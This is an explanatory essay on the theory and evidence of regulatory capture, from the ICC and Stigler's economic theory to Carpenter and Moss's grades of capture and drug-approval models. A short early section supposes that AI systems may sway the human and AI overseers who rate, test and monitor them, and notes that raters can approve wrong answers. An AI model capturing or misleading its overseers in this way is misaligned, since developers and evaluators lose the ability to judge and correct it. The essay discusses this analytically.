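# Regulatory Capture: The Theory, the Evidence and What They Say About AI Systems Influencing Their Overseers

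## Regulators, the firms they oversee and what capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated party intentionally and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. This definition adapts one from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In that collection, scholars from several disciplines re-examined the charge of capture, which commentators had made freely after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010. The charge is much older and developed around American railroads. It now bears on artificial intelligence because AI companies may capture the governments that regulate them, and AI systems may sway the people and other AI systems that check their work.

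### Who checks whom, and for whom

A city council that wants restaurant food to be safe can't inspect every kitchen itself, so it sets up a health department whose inspectors visit and report. The council, acting for the diners, is the principal, the party for whom the checking is done. The inspector is the overseer, a term for anyone who checks another's conduct, and the restaurant is the regulated party. The inspector sees the kitchen only on the day of a visit, perhaps twice a year. The cook is there every day and knows things the inspector doesn't, such as how long the chicken sat out on Tuesday.

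A national legislature is in the same position as the council, and it delegates for much the same reason. The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) explains in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that a legislature produces law by bargaining among its members, and that the time and effort this takes rise steeply with the number of members. A legislature with more business therefore can't simply add members, as a firm with more orders can add staff, so it passes the work to agencies. It then watches each agency less closely as newer problems take up its time. The subject matter is another reason to delegate. James Landis (1960), reviewing the federal agencies, thought that atomic energy, telecommunications, natural gas and jet aircraft all called for more surveillance by government.

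Most agencies have some mixture of four powers: to set rules, to grant or refuse licences, to inspect, and to punish. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which the US Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads, gained its powers gradually. According to Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, it gained the power to prescribe maximum rates in 1906 and a say over minimum rates, new lines and the abandonment of old ones in 1920. Congress extended its authority to trucks in 1935 and to most inland and coastal shipping in 1940. Formal powers are only part of an agency's work. In *The Regulatory Process*, the political scientist Marver Bernstein complained in the early 1960s that lawyers studied hearings and court cases but neglected the choice of which cases to bring, investigations, negotiated orders and the daily business of getting firms to comply. An agency has wide discretion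 in such matters and outsiders see little of them, which makes them a natural place to look for influence.

The regulated firm usually knows more than the agency about the things the agency has to judge. Public utility laws, for example, require an agency to work out a company's costs and hold its prices to them, but Posner doubted that anyone had the tools to do it. Laufer (2023), in *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, also points out that few people outside a drug manufacturer's laboratories may understand the drug well enough to advise the agency regulating it. Reformers used to answer that a standing commission would develop its own expertise, but Bernstein observed that nobody had tested this.

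The legislature has the same problem with the agency. It cannot see everything the agency has learned about the firm or what the agency has done with that knowledge, and the agency's staff do not want exactly what legislators want. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. Regulation involves two of them, because the agency also cannot see everything the firm does.

### What capture is not

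Bribery is closely related to capture, but either can occur without the other. An inspector who takes money to overlook one dirty fridge is corrupt, yet the department as a whole may still serve diners well. Officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 spill, took bribes and excessive gifts from companies, and most observers concluded that the agency had been captured. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* summarises a study by Christopher Carrigan, who found a broad public consensus behind the agency's most criticised policy, its preference for opening up new areas to energy production. The bribes therefore did not show that the companies had turned the agency away from what the public wanted.

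Ordinary lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and it can fail, or succeed because the lobbyist is right. If restaurant owners tell the council that a storage rule does nothing for safety, and the evidence supports them, changing the rule is good government. Researchers have trouble telling capture from this kind of persuasion because the two can look the same from outside. Susan Webb Yackee, a scholar of rulemaking, inferred capture at the US Department of Transportation from industry's heavy and consistently successful participation in its rulemaking. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if business had won the arguments on their merits.

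An incompetent overseer may also greatly benefit an industry without the industry doing anything, which is why the definition requires intent and action. Carpenter and Moss insist that a benefit to the firms is not enough to show capture, because it can come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence, error, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the firms. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real cases, but think it is far more common to see capture where there is none.

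Regulators and firms may also honestly agree. Bernstein noticed that where regulation protects health and safety, the agency's view of the public interest tends to be close to the firm's view of its own business interest, since no company wants to build an unsafe reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine. This is true only up to a point, because a company has reason to pay for safety until the next precaution costs more than it would save the company, and some of the harm from an accident falls on other people. Agreement between regulator and industry is therefore weak evidence for or against capture unless one knows what they agreed on.

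### The idea before 1971

For roughly seventy years after 1887, most writers on economic policy believed that governments regulate because the public demands a remedy for markets that work badly or unfairly, a view scholars now call the public-interest theory. Posner traces the theory to two assumptions, that markets are fragile and that regulation costs almost nothing. Anyone who accepts both can find some market defect to justify any scheme of regulation.

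The theory predicts that regulation will cluster in industries prone to monopoly, or in those that impose large costs or confer large benefits on outsiders. Posner read some fifteen years of research as showing that it did not. Governments were fixing prices and limiting entry in trucking, taxis, airlines and stockbroking, where he saw no special defect to correct. He also objected that economists could explain how people pursuing their own interests in a market produce an efficient result, but nobody had explained how a public wish for good policy becomes a statute, given that a majority may gain more by voting for measures that exploit everyone else. Weingast (1978), however, noted in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* that Congress had created nearly all the independent commissions in fields with a recognisable market failure, and at moments of public concern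 about it.

Some political scientists had already taken a different view, accepting that reformers had founded the commissions in good faith and asking what happened afterwards. Samuel Huntington's article on the ICC, the classic case study, starts from the premise that an agency needs political support to keep its budget and legal authority and to fend off rivals. The ICC's first supporters were farmers and commercial shippers, who had suffered from exorbitant and discriminatory railroad rates. Up to the First World War, they and a sympathetic public supported it against the railroads and, at first, the courts. That support then faded because shippers lost interest once the commission had ended the worst abuses, farmers lost political influence as the country moved to the cities, and the presidents of the 1920s disliked restrictive regulation. Meanwhile, the railroads had decided to accept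 the commission, and it came to rely on their support. Huntington set out to show what the railroads got in return.

Huntington's most striking figures compare freight rates with wholesale prices. In the decade before 1918, the commission had refused most requests for general rate increases. From 1924 to 1929, it held rates at about 165 per cent of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had settled at about 140 per cent. By 1932, wholesale prices had fallen more than 30 per cent from 1929, while freight rates had risen slightly. Huntington called the gap between freight rates and wholesale prices the price of railroad support.

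The figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Huntington records that in 1920 Congress had ordered the commission to set rates that would give the railroad industry as a whole a fair return on its capital, so the commission was partly following the law when it set generous rates. When inflation closed the gap after 1946, he treated the speed with which rates kept pace as further proof that the commission favoured the railroads, so it is unclear what pattern would have counted as evidence against his view.

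The history of trucking is stronger evidence of capture. In 1932 the commission acknowledged that shippers were hardly asking for protection from high truck charges, and that the demand for regulation came mainly from the railroads, which wanted minimum charges imposed on their new competitors. It still endorsed regulation. Railroad representatives helped draft the bills, while farm organisations and most industrial shippers opposed them. In 1935 Congress gave the commission power to regulate trucking.

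In return, the railroads gave the commission political support. In 1950 President Truman sent Congress nearly identical plans to strengthen the chairmen of several commissions. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the Senate hearings, and the Senate rejected the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13, while similar plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission survived. No commissioner in this account takes money, but the commission gets protection and the railroads get favourable decisions, an arrangement that could last without anyone stating it.

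Huntington thought it was also ruining the commission. "Marasmus" is a medical word for wasting away, and he meant that the ICC had tied itself to a declining industry and alienated truckers, barge lines, farmers and other departments. He proposed ending its independence and dividing its regulatory work among three bodies inside the Department of Commerce.

Accounts of this history often quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking the ICC's repeal. Olney wrote that the older such a commission grew, the more it would incline to the railroads' view. Huntington quoted him as a far-sighted statesman, and later writers treated the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected capture.

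Three years after Huntington described one agency, Bernstein (1955) described a pattern for all regulatory commissions in "The Life Cycle of Regulatory Commissions", a chapter of *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*. In Weingast's summary of the life-cycle view, a mass reform movement gets an agency created, and for a time the agency regulates vigorously on the movement's behalf. Once the movement fades, the industry is the only group still rewarding politicians who take an interest, and the agency begins to act for the industry.

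Posner thought the life-cycle idea was a hypothesis that lacked a theory. It did not explain why an industry strong enough to take over an agency could not stop the legislature from creating it, or why only the regulated firms could capture the agency when their customers had as much at stake. Nor did it explain whom the ICC would favour once it regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, whose interests conflict. Huntington's evidence offers an answer to this last problem for one agency, but the life-cycle idea offers no general one. Posner also disputed the claim that regulation began in the public interest. He argued that the railroads had supported the 1887 Act because price discrimination was breaking up their cartels, and that the later 1906 law was harder on them. He conceded that other groups had also wanted the 1887 Act, so his argument weakens the life-cycle idea but does not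 refute it.

Weingast objected that some agencies recover from capture. In his model, an agency follows whichever groups reward politicians at the polls, so it drifts toward industry when voters lose interest and can drift back when their interest returns. He tested this on the budgets of agencies in five fields. He reasoned that serving scattered consumers costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so appropriations should show which group Congress means to benefit. His model did better than its rivals in every field except food and drugs, where none of the models fitted. The measure is indirect and he called the results preliminary, but they are evidence against the idea that agencies simply become captured as they age.

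The next large step came in 1971, when the economist George Stigler recast regulation as something an industry buys.

### AI companies and AI systems as regulated parties

Discussions of capture and AI usually concern a company. The AI developer is the regulated party, a government agency is the overseer, and the legislature and the public are the principal. Like the railroads, the developer has money, lobbyists and jobs to offer. It also knows more about its products than any official does. The older literature applies to this case with little adjustment.

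The other question treats the AI system itself as the regulated party. Its overseers are the developer's staff, outside evaluators, users who notice when something goes wrong and, increasingly, other AI systems that grade or monitor its work. The developer, a regulated party in the first question, is a principal here. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a company with great influence over its government might still check its own models strictly. Intent is also harder to establish for an AI system than for a railroad, whose executives left letters that historians can read.

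An AI system's overseers interact with it mostly during training and in testing before release. In training, the model produces several answers to the same request, raters (people or other models) mark the ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those. This trains the model to give answers that raters approve of, and raters can approve of a wrong answer. Before release, staff and sometimes outside evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and for how it behaves when it could gain from misconduct. The developer uses the results to help decide whether to release the model, restrict it or train it further.

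## Stigler's theory: regulation as something an industry buys

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, explained how an industry comes to control its regulator, which the life-cycle idea had not done. His central thesis was that regulation normally "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated regulation as a product that political parties sell to industries in return for whatever helps the parties win elections.

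### What the state can offer

Unlike a company, a government has the power to coerce. It can take people's money through taxes and forbid them to do business without its permission. Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from this power.

The most obvious benefit an industry can seek from the state is a cash subsidy. By 1968, US airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies, whether or not they carried mail. But cash attracts new firms that want a share of it. Stigler used this point to explain the quotas that limited American oil imports. By his figures, the quotas cost the country $5 billion or more a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. He thought refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to refining.

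Most industries would therefore rather control who may enter. A law that requires a licence keeps rivals out more cheaply than anything firms can do for themselves. The number of licensed motor carriers in the United States fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, even though truck freight was growing fast and thousands of applicants applied for licences each year. Stigler also cited research by his student Sam Peltzman, which found that federal deposit insurance had cut the rate of new bank openings by 60 per cent. Stigler had at first refused to believe this finding. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes Peltzman's recollection that Stigler, who then thought regulation had little effect on anything, told him to come back in six months "with the right answer".

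An industry also gains when the government hampers products that compete with its own, or promotes products that people use alongside them. Butter producers would like people to eat less margarine and more bread, and building trade unions have used building codes to resist labour-saving materials. Firms that have kept newcomers out may still want the government to fix prices, because otherwise they can lose their profits by competing with one another, as licensed trucking firms could by adding trucks.

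These benefits come with drawbacks for the industry. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so the smallest oil refineries got import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, while the largest got only 3.8 per cent. Official reviews cause delay. Outsiders also get a say, which is one reason railroads had trouble abandoning unprofitable lines.

### Why voters allow it

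Regulation of this kind costs the public more than it gives the industry, and Stigler thought a direct, informed vote would have ended the oil quotas. But voters rarely get such a vote. They choose representatives every few years, on many issues at once, and someone who hardly cares about oil policy has the same vote as someone who cares a great deal. Spread over some 200 million Americans, the $5 billion cost came to about $25 each, which hardly made it worth studying import policy, while a refining company had far more at stake.

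A group that knows its interest still needs somebody to pay for the campaign. The economist Mancur Olson had analysed this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Every firm in an industry benefits from a favourable law, including those that gave nothing towards winning it, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. This temptation is weaker in a small group. If an industry has five equal firms, a firm that spends $1 million on lobbying gets a fifth of the gain, so it profits if the industry gains more than $5 million. If a million consumers would share a gain equally, one who spends $100 on a campaign breaks even only if it saves consumers a total of $100 million.

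Stigler relied on this kind of reasoning more than he defended it. He admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave, and he called it only a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. He also thought that the smallest industries usually can't afford to take part in politics, and that in an industry with very many members, such as farming, the political party may organise them itself. With these allowances, the theory can explain the success of either a small group or a large one after the event, but it is less good at predicting which will win.

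According to Stigler, the industry gives votes and resources in exchange for regulation, including campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He conjectured that many politicians are lawyers because any company can hire a congressman's law firm, whereas it could reward a doctor in Congress only with bribes. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies and gains little in return, because the people each favour harms seldom change their votes over it. An AI system normally has no votes, money or jobs to offer.

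Stigler concluded that scolding the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He expected the commissioners to behave differently only if their political support and rewards no longer depended on how they served the carriers.

### Truck weights and occupational licences

Stigler tested the theory on state laws that limited truck weights and licensed occupations. By the early 1930s every state limited truck weights. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had reason to want low limits. Stigler expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where the average railroad haul was long (because trucks competed mainly over short distances), and where more of the roads had a high-quality surface.

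The results for four-wheel trucks fitted all three expectations, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits among the 48 states. States where the average rail haul was 100 miles longer tended to have weight limits about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the factors accounted for only a quarter of the variation, and the link with road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance, although Stigler wrote that all three factors were statistically significant.

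The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a rival explanation, which Carrigan and Coglianese describe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. States with long rail hauls may have been sparsely populated. In such states, goods travel farther and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about the public might also have allowed heavier trucks. Stigler's analysis can't separate the two explanations because it leaves out population density.

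Stigler also reports that Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Safety doesn't explain the difference, because serving a second station doesn't make a truck more dangerous. The rule is good evidence of railroad influence in those two states, but Stigler's statistics are weak evidence about the rest.

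Licensing gives an occupation control over entry, because working without a licence is a crime. Stigler reasoned that an occupation would win licensing earlier in states where it was larger, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities and could organise more easily. He looked up the year in which each state first licensed eleven occupations, including barbers, embalmers and dentists. Of the 22 relationships he estimated, he counted nine as statistically significant, all in the direction he expected. Several of the other thirteen went against his prediction. When he pooled the occupations, city living still predicted when licensing came, but size did not.

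Stigler wrote that the results were "not robust", which he blamed partly on crude data. For example, he used the number of barbers in 1930, although 14 states had begun licensing them by 1910. He also found that members of licensed professions earned more in 1960 than members of unlicensed ones, averaging about $8,700 a year against $5,800. He assumed that this difference existed before licensing, but licensing may have caused it.

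Carrigan and Coglianese add that licensing may protect customers who can't judge quality for themselves. If so, well-meaning states would also license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more urban. Stigler's figures on vets count against this view. Vets' customers are livestock farmers, who can organise against higher fees, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. If those states had wanted to protect farmers from bad vets, they should have introduced licensing earlier.

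### A politician who has to please consumers too

In the simplest version of Stigler's theory, the industry gets the regulation it wants in return for its political support. Peltzman, by then Stigler's colleague at the University of Chicago, gave consumers some influence too in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, a politician sets the price that wins the most support. A higher price raises profits and the industry's support, but it angers consumers. The politician's best price usually lies between the competitive price, which just covers costs, and the price a monopolist would choose.

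A simplified example shows why. Suppose that people buy 100 − P units of a product when its price is P, and that each unit costs 20 to make. The industry's profit is (P − 20)(100 − P). Consumers' gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, and here it equals (100 − P)²/2. If the politician counts a dollar of profit as worth w dollars of consumer surplus, the politician chooses P to maximise

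w(P − 20)(100 − P) + (100 − P)²/2

and, for any w of 1 or more, the best price is

P = (120w − 100)/(2w − 1).

| How the politician counts profit | Price | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as consumer surplus (w = 1) | 20 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Double (w = 2) | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| Only profit counts | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

Even a politician who gives industry profit twice the weight of consumer losses would set the price at 46.7, well below the monopoly price of 60. Raising the price from 20 to 46.7 costs consumers $1.25 for each dollar the industry gains, but raising it from 46.7 to 60 would cost them $3.50.

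In the model, regulation can also lower prices. In an industry where firms would otherwise compete, such as trucking, a politician who counts profit double raises the price from 20 to 46.7. Where a single firm, such as an electricity company, would otherwise charge the monopoly price, the same politician lowers it from 60 to 46.7. Stigler's 1971 article grew out of a 1962 study of electricity by him and Claire Friedland, which found no evidence that regulation lowered prices. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues report in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, a collection of anniversary essays, that later work overturned this finding and showed that regulation had kept electricity prices down. Peltzman's model fits that result more easily than Stigler's does. But almost any price between 20 and 60 fits Peltzman's model unless one can measure w independently.

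Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, shifted attention from the politician to the contest between groups. In his model, set out in *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), policy depends on how much pressure each group applies compared with the others, so a group only has to organise better than its opponents. Becker also argued that waste limits how much a group can take. As the price in the example rises, consumers lose more for each dollar the industry gains, so they have more reason to resist and the industry has less reason to push. By the same logic, a policy that corrects a market failure has an advantage, because its winners gain more than its losers lose. Self-interested groups might therefore produce some of the laws that the public-interest theory predicts. Becker's argument is weakest where losses are small and scattered, as with the oil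 quotas, because the losers may never notice them.

### Deregulation and the laws that industry opposed

Soon after Stigler's article appeared, the US government began to dismantle much of the regulation he had in mind. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it loosened or removed controls on prices and entry in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, often against strong resistance from the regulated firms. If those firms had bought the regulation and were still profiting from it, they should have been able to keep it.

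In his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman describes an earlier attempt that he watched fail. In 1970 and 1971 he sat on a committee in the Nixon administration that wanted more competition in trucking and railroads. The truckers and the Teamsters, their drivers' union, lobbied hard against the idea, while the railroads and shippers who stood to gain did little to support it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that most members had truckers and a Teamsters branch in their districts, and the plan died. Stigler would have predicted all of this. But a few years later Ford, as president, told his economic advisers that he wanted a deregulation bill within 18 months. Within five years of that order, everything on the committee's 1971 agenda had become law.

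Peltzman defended the economic theory in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989). He argued that regulation can use up the profits that give an industry reason to defend it. When the government keeps prices high, firms compete in other ways, which raises their costs. A host of the podcast Capitalisn't, in *Who Will Regulate the Regulators*, recalls that first-class passengers from New York to San Francisco once had a pianist on board. If such spending pushed the unit cost in the example above from 20 to 46.7, consumers would still pay the high price, but the firms would make no profit. The industry would then have little reason to fight for regulation, and a politician could please consumers by ending it.

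This explanation fits the railroads, whose profits from regulation had disappeared by the time the largest of them, the Penn Central, went bankrupt in 1970. It fits trucking less well, because trucking companies and their drivers were still gaining from regulation in 1971 and lobbied to keep it. In his later essay, Peltzman put more weight on changes in the 1970s that made the old system harder for politicians to support. Inflation made falling prices politically valuable, and Congress grew tired of covering the Penn Central's losses after nationalising it. He also conceded that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

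The environmental, workplace-safety and consumer-safety laws of the same period are just as hard for Stigler's theory to explain, because industries resisted nearly all of them. He had allowed for burdensome regulation, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he treated it as exceptional. Burdensome laws may still help large firms, which can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Peltzman, for example, thinks the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. But a firm can benefit from a law it never wanted. Carpenter points out that the drug companies with most to gain from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought hard against both.

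The legal scholar Richard Epstein suggests that the outcome depends on how many people are paying attention. When an issue becomes notorious, public pressure can produce a law over an industry's objections. The industry may then get its way on the details once the public has moved on.

### What later reviewers kept and rejected

Carrigan and Coglianese think Stigler exaggerated the power of business, partly because he wrote that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" when he had studied only two kinds of it. He also treated legislators and agency officials as a single seller, although their incentives differ and later models separate them. He assumed that whatever helps an industry must hurt the public. Carrigan and Coglianese would keep his method. He measured influence by degree, in pounds of truck weight, instead of asking whether an agency was captured, and he looked for its source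 in what officials stand to gain or lose.

The fiftieth-anniversary reviewers disagreed more about the thesis than about the method. Coglianese wrote that "we are all Stiglerians now", since it has become common sense to ask what business wants from a regulation. Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, called the thesis false as a general rule. His counterexamples include a 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which carmakers strenuously opposed and officials expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Sunstein had some part in the rules he lists, so he is hardly a neutral judge of them, but the carmakers' opposition doesn't depend on his opinion. Carpenter agreed that the theory fails for many regulations, but thought Stigler had in mind whole systems of control over an industry, not single rules like this one.

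Carpenter objected mainly to how Stigler inferred motives. In 1975 Stigler had written that researchers should deduce what policymakers intended from a policy's effects. Carpenter had shown with a mathematical model that this inference can be wrong. An agency that approves new products has more data on older, larger firms, so it is less uncertain about them and may treat them more favourably even if nobody has influenced it. He and his colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration better than Stigler's did.

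Peltzman proposed keeping only half of Stigler's thesis. He rejected the claim that industries generally acquire regulation, since they often resist it when it is new. But he accepted that once an agency exists, firms learn how to deal with it and usually play a prominent part in what it does. The economist Andrei Shleifer described a similar sequence among American firefighters. Between 1987 and 2017, the number of fires fell by 43 per cent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 per cent. Many firefighters now race ambulances to medical emergencies, where Shleifer thinks they save few lives, if any. In his view, officials who misunderstood the evidence began this policy, and the firefighters' unions have since made it impossible to reverse.

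## Weak, strong and corrosive capture, and what counts as proof

Whether the firefighters' success counts as capture depends on how one reads the definition that Carpenter and Moss use. Under it, the industry must repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Sending firefighters to medical emergencies did not begin that way, but it may have become capture once the unions set out to preserve it.

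"Industry" is shorthand here, because Carpenter and Moss accept that a union or a group of activists can also capture a regulator. Capture can happen in a legislature, as Stigler thought it had with truck weights, or in an agency that applies a sound law badly. Capture also has to be a pattern, so one lenient inspection doesn't qualify, but Cary Coglianese points out in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that nobody has agreed how many weakened rules or missed inspections are enough.

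The public interest is much harder to define. Some people take it to be what democratic majorities choose over a long period, and others whatever policy brings the largest benefits after costs. Carpenter and Moss don't choose between these views, and ask only that researchers state an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. In an essay that ProMarket republished from RegBlog, Carpenter later suggested judging it in practice by what Congress intended in statutes that the president signed and the courts upheld. This test can detect capture in an agency that ignores its statute, but not capture of the legislature itself. Railroad representatives helped draft the 1935 trucking law, for example, and an agency that applied it faithfully would pass the test.

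To meet Carpenter and Moss's condition on intent, at least part of the industry must actively and knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. On a literal reading, a company that sincerely believed its preferred rule was best for everyone would not meet this condition, however hard it lobbied and however wrong it was.

### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss think most capture is partial, so they grade it by how much of a regulation's value survives. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their collection, they express this as an equation. If a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and capture does harm C, the regulation is worth B − K − C to the public. Suppose a safety regulation brings benefits of 160 at a cost of 60, so it would be worth 100 without capture.

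| | No capture | Weak capture | Strong capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits minus costs (B − K) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harm from capture (C) | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| Value to the public | 100 | 60 | −20 |
| Change if the government abolishes the regulation | −100 | −60 | +20 |
| Change if a reform halves the harm from capture | 0 | +20 | +60 |

Capture is weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, which in this example means that C is below 100. Abolishing the weakly captured regulation would leave the public 60 worse off, so even a modest reform would be better. When capture is strong, abolition would leave the public 20 better off. But a reform that halved the harm would leave it 60 better off, so abolition is best only if nobody can repair the agency. Carpenter and Moss concede this, and in their definition they assume that some capture is too entrenched to reform.

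An industry's control over an agency is separate from the value of what the agency does. If another regulation was worth 10 to the public before capture, capture that reduced its value by 15 would be strong, although it would do much less damage than the weak capture in the table. An agency could also do whatever its industry wanted and be only weakly captured, if the result was still better for the public than no regulation. Moss and Carpenter expect heavy industry control and strong capture to usually occur together, and they suspect that both are rare.

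Researchers who classify regulation as either good or captured tend to favour abolishing the captured kind. Carpenter and Moss make this criticism of a 2002 article by the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues. Djankov's team studied the rules for starting a business in many countries, found no visible benefit to the public, and concluded that politicians and bureaucrats seemed to gain most. Djankov and others at the World Bank then set up a programme that encouraged governments to relax such rules. Some of those governments may have had weakly captured rules that were worth repairing, and a comparison using such broad data could easily miss them.

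### Capture that weakens the rules

Huntington, Bernstein and Stigler worried mostly about regulation that shut out competitors, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. In corrosive capture, an industry gets rules or enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss offer these rulings as plausible examples of corrosive capture, but don't show that the banks brought them about. They are slower to suspect capture when a legislature relaxes a law, because voters can hold legislators to account.

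They believe that corrosive capture has largely replaced the older kind. Environmental and safety agencies oversee many industries at once, and a firm under such an agency usually cares more about reducing its compliance costs than about using regulation against its rivals. Firms also find it easier to unite behind lower costs, which help all of them, than behind barriers that help some at the expense of others. Posner saw the same change, but in his chapter for the 2014 collection he suggested retiring the term "regulatory capture", since firms that want weaker rules aren't taking control of a regulator to use it against competitors.

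Corrosive capture also calls for a different remedy. If an agency has stopped enforcing a safety rule, abolishing the rule gives the industry the rest of what it wanted. Where corrosive capture is strong, Moss and Carpenter suggest replacing the agency with a better one. France replaced its medicines regulator in 2012 after a scandal over the drug Mediator. The United States replaced the Minerals Management Service after the 2010 oil spill, although Carrigan's study suggests that capture may not have been that agency's problem.

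It can be hard to say whether the industry has gained at all. Coglianese imagines lobbyists who cut the cost of a new rule from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion. Their industry is better off than it would be under the stricter rule but worse off than under no rule. Anyone who calls this corrosive capture has to show that the stricter rule would have served the public better.

### What a diagnosis has to show

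Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence on three points:

- an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The 1935 trucking law comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The Interstate Commerce Commission admitted that the demand for regulation came mainly from the railroads, and Congress then changed the law in their favour. One would still have to argue that regulating trucks was bad for the public, and estimate what Congress would have done without the railroads. Researchers can observe lobbying but not influence, as Coglianese notes, because influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without lobbying. Carpenter and Moss think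 the closest American case is airline regulation by the Civil Aeronautics Board, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. Wallach reads this as an admission that probably no case meets the standard without controversy.

Much of the evidence usually given for capture falls well short of proof. In his 1892 letter, Olney told the railroad president Charles Perkins that the courts had limited the commission until its supervision was almost entirely nominal. He said it satisfied the public's wish for supervision and could protect the railroads from harsher laws. Olney was not a detached observer, since one of his clients kept him on its payroll after he became attorney general in 1893, according to Gordon in *Olney, Richard (1835–1917)*. To use his letter as part of a proof, a historian would also need records of what the railroads did next and how the commission's decisions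 changed.

Motive is even weaker evidence of capture, because nearly every firm would profit from lenient treatment whether its regulator is honest or captured. Knowing that a firm has a motive therefore doesn't help to tell the two apart. Carpenter and Moss cite a character in a P. D. James crime novel who remarks that every death looks suspicious to someone who considers only motive.

Researchers have often inferred capture from who gains, as Stigler recommended. Noll (1989), in *Economic perspectives on the politics of regulation*, warned that this reasoning risks becoming a tautology. All regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners, and organisations that represent them, is almost certain to find some. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed in 1992 that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standard once they complied with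 it. He presumed that the cost of complying now protected them from new competitors. That may be right, but American laws often survive because they are difficult to change or because the public likes them, and either could also explain the firms' silence.

Stigler said it would contradict his theory if a group with more to gain and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less to gain and higher costs. The theory is therefore testable, as long as researchers measure those gains and costs before looking at who won.

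### How an uncaptured regulator can favour established firms

Gains to large firms are also poor evidence of capture because a regulator may know those firms better. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) develops the mathematical model behind this objection to Stigler, with drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its main example.

The regulator in his model must decide when to approve a new drug. It doesn't know how dangerous the drug is, but it learns more as trial results arrive. Approving a dangerous drug damages its reputation for protecting patients, and a later recall won't repair the damage. Waiting leaves patients without a treatment they want. Its best policy is to approve the drug once the estimated danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is strict at first, when more data could still change the regulator's mind, and loosens as uncertainty falls.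 The regulator gains nothing by pleasing one firm rather than another.

But some firms make safer drugs than others, and the regulator learns about a firm from its earlier products. Suppose that danger varies as much between firms as between the drugs of a single firm, and give each of these variances the value 1. The regulator then begins its review of a newcomer's drug with a total variance, or uncertainty, of 2. For a firm with four drugs already on the market, Carpenter's formula reduces the uncertainty about the firm to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so the total is 1.2. Suppose also that trial results arrive at a rate that reduces an initial uncertainty of V, after t years, to

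1/(1/V + t).

The newcomer then needs four months of trials to reduce the regulator's uncertainty to 1.2, the level at which the established firm's review began. If the two drugs are equally safe, the established firm can therefore expect quicker approval. Up to a point, the regulator will approve a drug from a firm with a worse-than-average safety record sooner than an identical drug from a firm it doesn't know.

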